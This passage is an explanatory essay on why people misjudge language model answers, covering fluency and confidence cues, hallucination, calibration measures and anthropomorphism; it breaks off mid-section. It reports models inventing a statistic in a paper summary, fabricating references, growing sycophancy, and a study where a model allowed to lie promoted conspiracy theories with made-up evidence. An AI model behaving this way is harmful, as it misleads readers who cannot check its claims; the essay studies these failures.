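# Why human heuristics for judging speakers misfire on language model outputs

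## How people judge a speaker, and how misplaced trust is measured

People learn much of what they know from what others tell them, and they decide whom to believe partly by how a speaker talks. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, writes answers that read like a knowledgeable person's. The prose is just as good when the answer is wrong, and readers often misjudge which answers to believe.

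In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April of that year to summarize a paper he had co-written about poetry and environmental change. Claude's summary included the claim that the paper had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems from community workshops in Manchester and Bristol. It didn't measure memory, and the figure 27% appears nowhere in it. The summary had the assured tone of an abstract, and a precise percentage looks like something somebody has checked, so a reader who didn't already know the paper would have had to open it to discover the error.

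Inventions like this are becoming rarer. Illingworth now mostly finds summaries that overstate a real source, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. Gubailovsky's Russian article *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* reports that a Stanford team rechecked known weaknesses and found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever invent references, though their tendency to agree with the user has grown. Results still depend heavily on the task. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites a check that found 44.5% of the references were fabricated in research proposals that a leading model drafted without grounding in the literature. Models also still get some easy questions wrong, and a lower error rate does not make the remaining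 errors easier to see. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind exam of how often models get easy questions right every time.

### Checks on the speaker and on the claim

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) named the set of mental checks people apply to a speaker and to a claim before believing it. Listeners gain a great deal from other people's knowledge, but speakers can be mistaken and can lie, so listening is beneficial only if the listener has some way to limit the damage. The paper compares epistemic vigilance to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else. Vigilance in this sense goes together with trust and is the opposite only of blind trust.

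People check a source for competence and honesty, and a reliable informant needs both. Track record is one guide, and even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. Another is what the speaker stands to lose, since misleading people they deal with every week will damage their reputation. But judging every speaker afresh on every topic takes effort, so people commonly fall back on a general impression. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues discuss, participants rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and the ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows that impressions form fast and change little, but not that they are accurate, and research on lie detection suggests that people are rather bad at judging dishonesty from a speaker's manner.

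Listeners check the content of a claim by comparing it with what they already believe. Someone who thinks Gil is a doctor will notice a clash on hearing that Gil is 22, because medical training takes years. This check takes little effort, since the listener uses only the beliefs that came to mind in understanding the sentence. But it works only if the listener holds a belief that the claim would contradict. Illingworth held such a belief, but a stranger would find the idea that poetry helps memory entirely plausible, so the claim would pass the check.

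Psychologists disagree about how much of this checking happens by default. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues taught participants invented facts about Hopi vocabulary and distracted some of them while a signal marked a statement as false. Those participants later tended to remember the statement as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept a statement first and examine it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a "Monishna" is, and they cite a later study in which automatic acceptance disappeared when a statement's falsity mattered, as with "Patrick is a good father". Their reply is good, though they consider several of their assumptions about vigilance speculative.

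Many of these checks rely on signs of competence, because a listener cannot inspect competence directly. *Cue validity* is how strongly an observable sign, such as a confident tone, goes with being right. Suppose a person's colleagues are right 90% of the time when they sound sure and 50% of the time when they hesitate. Believing them when they sound sure is then a sensible rule of thumb, or heuristic. Now suppose the same person consults a source that is right 70% of the time whether it sounds sure or not. The heuristic is now useless, but the person applies it as before and cannot notice the change from the tone itself.

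Kubsch argues that language models bring about a change of this kind. A confident human speaker has a reputation at stake and interests that others can weigh, and loses credibility over time if that confidence proves unfounded. Training a model to give answers that readers like reproduces the confident manner without those consequences. This responds to the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, who holds that people are hard to deceive. Kubsch says that even if Mercier is right about conversation between people, the conclusion would not carry over to language models. The argument is theoretical, and Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet measured vigilance as a disposition and tested it where a model is confidently wrong. It also needs qualifying, because the companies that make chatbots do have reputations and users can observe how often a chatbot has been right,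 although readers can't use either fact to identify which particular answer is wrong.

### How a language model produces text

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that come next. To answer a question, the trained model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) bases its explanation on the lack of labels in the training text marking statements as true or false. The model can therefore learn whatever follows a pattern, such as spelling, grammar and the tone of an abstract, and large models rarely get these wrong. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but the model can still easily produce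 text in the form of a date. The result can be a *hallucination*, a plausible statement that is false or has no basis, written in faultless prose.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They say this result follows from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whether or not the model predicts one word at a time. Later training could teach a model to decline when unsure, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. A guessed birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. When OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on short factual questions, one answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. The other answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly,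 and declined the rest. A ranking by correct answers alone puts the first model ahead. Human raters can also encourage guessing, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025).

### Measuring misplaced trust

To find out whether readers trust the right answers, researchers ask them for a *credence*, an estimate of the probability that a given answer is correct, and then compare it with whether the answer is correct. *Calibration* is how closely readers' credences match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers given a credence of 70% should be correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to give correct answers higher credences than wrong ones.

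A reader can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time and a reader gives every answer a credence of 80%, the reader is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point about models' confidence in their own answers in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, using a constant 60%.

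A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by credence, take the gap in each bin between average credence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average credence in bin − share right in bin|

Zero is perfect. They measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more credence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

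Credences describe belief. What a reader does with an answer needs separate measures, one for each way of going wrong:

- Overreliance = P(accept | wrong) = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- Underreliance = P(reject | right) = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

The table shows all four measures for three imaginary readers. Each reader sees 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and accepts an answer when their credence in it is above 50%.

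| Reader's credences | ECE | AUC | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 90% for 80 answers (72 of them right), 40% for 20 answers (8 of them right) | 0 | 0.75 | 40% | 10% |
| 45% for every right answer, 5% for every wrong one | 0.45 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

The reader in the bottom row sorts the answers perfectly but still rejects all of them, because the credences are below the threshold for acceptance. Lowering the threshold to 20% would fix this. No threshold can help the reader in the top row, who can only accept everything or reject everything. Kubsch describes this difference with two terms from signal detection theory. *Sensitivity* is how well someone tells sound output from unsound, and the *criterion* is how readily they accept it. A warning that only makes people more suspicious moves the criterion, so it reduces overreliance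 but increases underreliance. That increase can be large. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that withholds its less certain answers, with an AUC of 0.71 and an initial error rate of 25%. Reducing errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. A reader who discriminated equally well would face the same tradeoff.

Real readers have done worse than that. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 122 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The readers' AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which the readers never saw, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained usable information about the models' errors that readers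 did not get from the text. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are long out of date, and the researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. Most participants also knew too little about the multiple-choice subjects to check the answers. The experiment is best read as a test of how much the wording alone reveals when readers can do little to check the content.

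Overreliance figures also need careful reading. Because the formula counts only wrong answers, a reader who accepts everything scores 100% whether the model errs one time in five or one time in a thousand, although the harm differs. A simple count of accepted errors also registers overreliance when the reader already held the false belief and the model changed nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 addressed this problem by having participants commit to their own answer before seeing the advice, then letting them revise it. This design isolates the model's influence better, but people who ask a chatbot a question seldom write down their own answer first. Thirteen of the experiments measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance, which fits the complaint in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) that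 underreliance is understudied and can do as much harm.

All of this concerns *reliance*, which is a behavior, whereas *trust* is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects good things of them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that trust guides the intention to rely, but that actual reliance also depends on factors such as time pressure and workload. A programmer with a deadline may paste in code from a model she distrusts, and a patient who trusts a chatbot may still call the doctor because a mistake could do too much harm. An experiment that raises trust on a questionnaire therefore does not by itself show that people accept more wrong answers.

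Researchers disagree about why trust in language models and reliance on them so often fail to follow accuracy. One explanation is that fluent wording and a confident tone help identify knowledgeable people, but language models write this way whether they are right or wrong. Another is that people respond to a conversational program as if it had a mind, and trust it as they would a person who seemed to understand them. A third is that people defer to machines to save effort and because they expect machines to be competent and neutral. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) proposes that this expectation may matter more to people who distrust human advisers. A fourth explanation is that most reliance on language models is reasonable, because the models are usually right and checking takes time, so a sensible policy will mean accepting some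 errors.

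## The view that fluency and confidence no longer signal knowledge

On this view, judging speakers by how they talk is reasonable because people who know a subject usually talk about it differently from people who don't, and listeners notice the difference. The habit fails with language models because they sound the same with or without knowledge of the subject.

In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge each other's knowledge from what they write. One group answered general knowledge questions and described images from categories such as cartoons and basketball. A second group compared the descriptions in pairs and decided which writer knew more. Given one description from each writer, these evaluators chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Evaluators who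 knew little themselves relied on the number of specific statements, true or false, while those who knew more marked writers down for specific statements that were false.

An accuracy of 65% is modest, but the evaluators had only a few lines by a stranger to judge from. Even the novices' rule makes sense among people, since someone who doesn't know basketball soon runs out of specific things to write about it, but a language model can keep producing them. The invented 27% in the summary of Illingworth's paper is the sort of detail that would make a novice think a writer knowledgeable and make an expert doubt it.

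### How fluency and confidence come to count as evidence

*Processing fluency* is how easy a statement feels to take in, and greater fluency tends to make people more likely to believe it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) presented statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level and the easy-to-read ones true more often than that, although color had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

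Repetition has a similar effect. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of plausible statements on several occasions some weeks apart, repeating some of them each time. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect* and usually explain it by the fact that a statement is easier to take in the second time.

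The tendency to believe statements that are easy to read may be a learned rule rather than a defect of the mind. Unkelbach (2007) argues in *Reversing the Truth Effect* that fluency normally goes with truth, because people encounter a true statement more often than any particular false one. In a training phase, he reversed the link by making the true statements the hard-to-read ones. Afterwards, participants were more inclined to believe statements that were hard to read. If fluency works this way, readers judge a chatbot's fluent text by a rule they learned elsewhere. Extending the result to chatbots is still an inference, because the experiment used colored type to vary legibility, and a well-organized paragraph is easy to read in a different sense.

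The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of treating a speaker's expressed certainty as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had people compare two financial advisers who forecast whether stocks would rise. One gave moderate probabilities that matched the outcomes well, while the other gave extreme probabilities and was overconfident. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more.

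Listeners punish false confidence once they discover it. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports that people initially found confident witnesses more believable, but that an exposed error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail than when the witness had been unsure. Sounding certain is therefore risky for people, and that risk is part of what keeps a confident tone informative. But readers can penalize a confident answer only if they learn that it was wrong.

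### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows what happens when listeners apply such a habit to a source for which it isn't valid. Suppose a person gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, and that 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones are polished. That makes 480 polished right answers and 120 polished wrong ones, so 80% of the polished answers are right. Hearing polish should therefore raise a listener's credence in an answer from 0.6 to 0.8.

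Now imagine a language model that is also right 600 times in 1,000, but whose answers are polished 98% of the time either way. It gives 588 polished right answers and 392 polished wrong ones. A polished answer is right in 588 cases out of 980, which is 60%, exactly where the reader started. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the reason:

odds of being right after seeing polish = odds before × P(polished | right) ÷ P(polished | wrong)

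For the person, the ratio at the end is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 4. For the model, it is 0.98 ÷ 0.98, or 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Sounding expert gives the listener evidence only if the two rates differ, however high they both are.

The table applies the measures of calibration and discrimination to these imaginary sources.

| Source and reader | Credence after a polished answer | Polished answers that are right | ECE | AUC |
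|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, reader uses the usual habit | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Model, reader uses the same habit | 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Model, reader ignores polish | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |

Ignoring polish repairs the reader's calibration completely and leaves discrimination at chance.

The size of the overestimate also depends on how accurate the model is. If 95% of its answers were right, a reader with the same habit would give a polished answer a credence of about 98%, and the excess would shrink from 20 percentage points to 3. Discrimination would stay at 0.5. The view therefore predicts that readers of better models will overestimate them less than readers of older models did, but will be just as poor at picking out the errors that remain.

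### Magnus on the usual ways of judging a source

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus extends the argument about polish to the other ways people judge a source. When a shop's website lists an item as out of stock, he believes it without checking further, and he asks whether a reader could ever place this fairly ordinary trust in a chatbot. He thinks a published error rate wouldn't settle the matter, because the rate varies with the chatbot, the topic and the phrasing of the question, and companies change their systems between visits.

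Magnus considers five strategies. He argues that appeal to authority fails because a chatbot has a model of how people write about the world but not of the world itself. It therefore produces what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, statements made without concern for their truth. Magnus compares the chatbot to a program that learned chess from games mixed together with everything people have written about chess. Such a program might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer.

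Judging speakers by style depends on a link between knowing a field's language and knowing the field. A person picks up the language of physics by spending time on physics, and usually learns some physics along the way, so writing like a physicist is some reason to believe them. A language model learns the language directly from text, so the same style is no longer a reason to believe what it writes.

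Checking whether a chatbot's answer is plausible can expose some errors, but passing that check gives little reason to trust the answer. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label from a handful of philosophy papers, and it traced the name to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can reject that answer without knowing the thesis, because two of the three names don't match. A plausible answer may still be a guess, and a chatbot's wording doesn't distinguish guesses from assertions as a careful person's would.

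A reader can also test a source on topics they know and then trust it a little beyond them. This works with a person because it would be a coincidence if the person's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. It works less well with chatbots, whose answers are less even in quality. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis with no lead-in, it replied that it had no information. When he first asked about a related and much-discussed argument, it answered that question fairly well and then produced several paragraphs about the thesis, which were often terrible.

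The remaining strategy is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is hardly better than asking one chatbot once. Consulting a chatbot along with more traditional sources might work, but he sees little reason to include the chatbot.

The argument about style is stronger than the one about authority because it assumes much less. It requires only that a model's prose sound about as expert when it is wrong as when it is right. The argument about authority requires that a model trained on text represent nothing except text. Magnus discusses a case that challenges this claim, in which a model trained on records of the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a general chatbot would have this only as a small model inside its model of all discourse. That reply concedes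 quite a lot, since a model of the board is useful to a player even when it is part of a larger model.

Some of Magnus's examples are also out of date. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real, and it replied that it had found them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Many chatbots can now search the web and open the documents they cite. Asking the same question repeatedly is also more useful than Magnus allows. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put the same question to a model several times and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. A model that is making up an answer often gives a different one each time, so disagreement is a warning sign. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

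Magnus writes that his survey doesn't prove that chatbots are untrustworthy, and that readers may combine strategies that fail on their own. But his claim that timidity and confidence in a chatbot's language are parameters "set independently of the claims made" is too strong. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the model's internal probabilities carried information about likely errors, though its wording left most of it out.

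### Why training favors assured prose

Part of the reason is how developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In a common method, raters choose the better of two answers, and developers then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters chose. Raters who can't check the facts have to choose on other grounds.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) examined those grounds in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness and had people mark the errors. People noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers. The paper also gave preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models disproportionately more assertive. It tested an earlier generation of models, so its findings are best read as history. But if raters reward assertiveness in answers they can't check, as the paper describes, training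 raises the rate of assertive wording in both right and wrong answers. In the worked example, that pushes both rates toward 100% and their ratio toward 1.

Automatic tests also encourage guessing, because the usual scoring, which Kalai and colleagues criticize, favors even a wild guess over "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right would have an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and guessing would improve the expected score only when *p* was above one half. The usual scoring also doesn't reward a model for wording an unsure answer differently from a sure one.

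Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause besides rater preference. A model writes its explanation after giving an answer, and each new word has to fit the words already there, so the most probable continuation of "The answer is A" is an argument for A. They compare this to how people think better of an option after choosing it.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) gives this view some support. The researchers compared models' confidence in answers presented in the conversation as their own with their confidence in answers presented as the user's. Models were more confident in their own answers but no better calibrated. If flattery had been the main influence, models should have been more confident in the user's answers. The researchers also restored calibration to about the level of base models, which have only been pretrained, without any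 retraining. An assistant's excess confidence therefore seems to depend partly on how the conversation presents the answer.

A model's stated confidence can also change when its accuracy doesn't. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with psychological findings about people, who tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. The models' confidence varied even less with difficulty than people's does. When the researchers told the models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, stated confidence followed the stereotype while accuracy stayed the same. A user who asks a chatbot to answer like a leading specialist may therefore get a more confident answer that is no more likely to be right.

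### What readers can tell from the wording alone

The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of wording on readers. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each option and took the most probable option as its answer. They then prompted it again to explain that answer. For short-answer trivia questions, they prompted the model to judge its own answer true or false and recorded the probability of "true". In the two main experiments, 301 people each judged the answers to 40 questions, which were spread across the range of model confidence. They saw none of the probabilities.

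In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the model's default style. The other 179 read explanations that varied in length and in how confident they sounded. The researchers used their responses to estimate what would happen if the wording sounded as confident as the model internally was. The table gives both sets of results.

| Model | ECE: model's probabilities | ECE: readers, default wording | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUC: model's probabilities | AUC: readers, default wording | AUC: readers, matched wording |
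|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default wording, there is a gap between readers and the model in both calibration and discrimination, and the discrimination gap is steadier. Readers' calibration with GPT-4o was only a little worse than the model's, but they were as bad at spotting its wrong answers as readers of the older models were. This roughly matches the worked example, where calibration can improve a good deal while discrimination stays near chance.

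In the second experiment, the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, then gave a long explanation (median 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none, which left a bare statement of about nine words. Readers' credences rose with each step up in sureness and in length. The longer explanations didn't help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical test favored no difference.

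The novices in Bower's experiment are a good comparison for the effect of length. They gave credit for the number of specific statements, and a long explanation contains more of those. Processing fluency doesn't fit the effect well, because nine words are easier to take in than a hundred.

The experiment did not fully separate the effect of sureness from the effect of content. The researchers prompted the model to explain why it was not sure, so the unsure explanations sometimes included reasons against the answer. In one, about two carts that collide and stick together, the model gave a bad reason for doubting the right answer and then named another option as correct, so a reader who lost confidence at that point was responding to more than tone. An additional experiment with 81 people partly addressed this problem by having the model rewrite its default explanation to sound more or less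 sure, which kept more of the reasoning in place. The matched wording again improved both measures.

This improvement is simulated, because no reader used a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence. The researchers kept only the responses in which the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept unsure explanations when the model's probability was 0.65 or less and sure ones when it was above 0.75. They chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, so the gain looks larger than it would be with new readers. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203. Both are still better than with default wording, but the improvement is about half as large as in the table. The case for hedged wording as a remedy depends on more than this experiment, but the result does show that readers respond sensibly to expressions of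 doubt.

Readers who recognized a doubtful answer could seldom improve on it. On the multiple-choice questions they also gave their own answers, which agreed with the model's in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped readers judge when to doubt the model but didn't make their own answers more accurate.

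### Eloquent errors and invented evidence

Communication scientists in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

The two chatbots in that comparison differ in both eloquence and accuracy, which limits what the tie can prove. If eloquence adds some amount to a rating and errors subtract some amount, a tie means the two amounts are equal. If both are zero, eloquence has no effect, which would count against the view. If both are above zero, eloquence made up for the errors, as the view predicts, but the errors still lowered the ratings, so readers must have noticed at least some of them. The result fits a reader who considers both manner and content but gives manner too much weight, not one who ignores content.

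In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory and prompted it in a way that allowed lying. Belief moved substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who talked to a model promoting the theory even rated it as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who talked to a model debunking it.

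Trust went up where accuracy didn't, which fits the view, but another of the paper's results suggests that fluency wasn't the main reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. A model under that instruction can write just as fluently, but without the invented or misleading evidence. Costello and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models persuade because they can supply a lot of relevant evidence, which would explain the drop. People seem to have been weighing the evidence they got, which is hardly gullible, without being able to tell which of it was made up.

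For a reader who can't check them, details and reasons serve as signs of knowledge, much as tone does. They are probably more important than tone, judging by the effect of length in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. A version of the view that covers only confident phrasing and good grammar would leave them out.

### How far knowledge protects a reader

If readers rely on manner because they can't judge content, people who know the subject should rely on manner less. Bower's better-informed evaluators fit this prediction, since they held false details against a writer. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate, and their own characteristics were the strongest predictors of how credible they found the material. Those who accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate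 change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger found it more credible. After accounting for these differences, a positive tone and richer content were still associated with higher credibility. The findings are correlations, and most people have already made up their minds about climate change, so manner could influence them less than it would on an unfamiliar question.

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew. For example, one statement said that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. People who could name the kilt when asked still rated this statement as truer if they had seen it before. They didn't always use what they knew. Similarly, a reader who skims a chatbot's fluent answer may not stop to compare it with what they know.

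Feeling knowledgeable doesn't help much either. Steyvers and colleagues divided readers of GPT-3.5's answers by how well they expected to do on a topic. In telling correct answers from incorrect ones, those with higher expectations had an AUC of 0.600 and the rest 0.579, with no evidence of a real difference. Few of these readers were experts, so the comparison doesn't show how specialists would do. The safest conclusion is that knowledge makes readers less swayed by fluency and confidence when it bears on the particular claim and they think to apply it.

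### Differences between models

The worked example assumed a ratio of exactly 1 for a polished answer from an imaginary model, but the ratio for a real model has to be measured. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compared how confident models sounded with how often they were right on multiple-choice questions in several languages. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded very certain, but about 15% of those answers were still wrong. The accuracy of two Llama models barely changed with how certain they sounded. A reader would have been right to give GPT-4o's tone a little weight and Llama's none, but can't tell from the text of an answer which kind of model wrote it.

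More recent models don't share a common pattern. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to an author aged 17, 28 or 45 and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. Anyone who trusted the more confident of these two models would have chosen the less accurate one. Within five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or slightly higher on wrong answers.

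Lee picked only three answers, all of which run against stereotype, so the study can't show how common such failures are. Stated percentages also differ from a confident tone. Still, several models made the mistake that this view attributes to people, treating a writing style as evidence about the writer when it was misleading. The 17-year-old had written in a formal, hedged style, and the weaker models mostly took the answer for an adult's.

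Some signs that people rely on may even indicate lower accuracy. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that training models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as giving medical advice.

A rare hesitation can be informative even when confidence is not. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time and hedge on 2% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 answers, 948 would sound confident, of which 588 would be right and 360 wrong. That is 62% accuracy, only two percentage points above the model's overall rate. Of the 52 hedged answers, only 12, or 23%, would be right. A reader would therefore learn almost nothing from this model's confidence but would have good reason to take every hedge seriously.

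## The view that people treat a language model as a person

The second view of misplaced trust holds that readers take a chatbot's answer as the words of someone who knows things and means what they write, and then apply the checks they would use on a person. When a colleague hesitates before answering, for example, listeners infer that she has doubts because they assume she is someone who can have them. On this view, readers make the same assumption about a chatbot. The first view requires only that a sign such as polish no longer indicates accuracy.

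Psychologists call the tendency to attribute human qualities, such as understanding or feeling, to something that is not human *anthropomorphism*. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) argues that throughout human evolution, fluent and responsive conversation came only from living bodies that had to keep themselves alive. Even infants too young to speak treat turn-taking as a sign of an agent. People have long had puppets, letters and recorded voices, but a person supplied the words for each, and none could keep up a conversation alone. A language model can, so the brain takes its replies as evidence of a living speaker.

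Macrine uses this to explain why people apologize to a coding assistant, or feel reassured when a chatbot "listens", even though they accept that it has no inner life. If the form of the conversation triggers these responses, that belief won't prevent them. The responses should also grow stronger the more closely a system reproduces human conversation, whatever the user believes about the system, but this prediction has not yet been confirmed. The evolutionary part of the view may be unnecessary, since everyone alive today learned to talk among people and could have picked up the same expectation in childhood.

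### ELIZA and the social treatment of computers

The idea is nearly as old as the chatbot. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a template. It could answer "It seems that you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

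Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, although the program had no purpose. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

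This became known as the *ELIZA effect*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanism justifies. The anecdote about the secretary is weaker evidence for the effect than its fame suggests, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary. Freire and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of a speaker soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a lasting impression may still be wrong, because a better imitation could produce a stronger ELIZA effect.

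In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford ran experiments under the heading "computers are social actors". They took findings about how people treat each other and tested whether they still held when a computer replaced one of the people. In one experiment, participants took a lesson from a computer and then rated how well it had taught them. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer gave it higher ratings than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher is asking. In another, participants applied gender stereotypes to computers that differed only in whether the voice was male or female.

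In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon argued that a few social cues, such as words and turn-taking, trigger well-practiced social rules before people ask whether the rules apply. They did not conclude that people think computers have minds. Their participants were experienced users who denied that they would treat a computer as a person. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents survey results about ChatGPT's consciousness as consistent with this research, but the fit is loose. The surveys record what people believe about ChatGPT, while Nass and Moon were explaining behavior that people's beliefs didn't support.

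These habits may also fade. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the politeness experiment and did not find the effect. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. People may also stop responding socially to chatbots, though a chatbot gives far more social cues than a desktop computer.

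### When people see a mind, and what kind

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that three factors determine how strongly people anthropomorphize.

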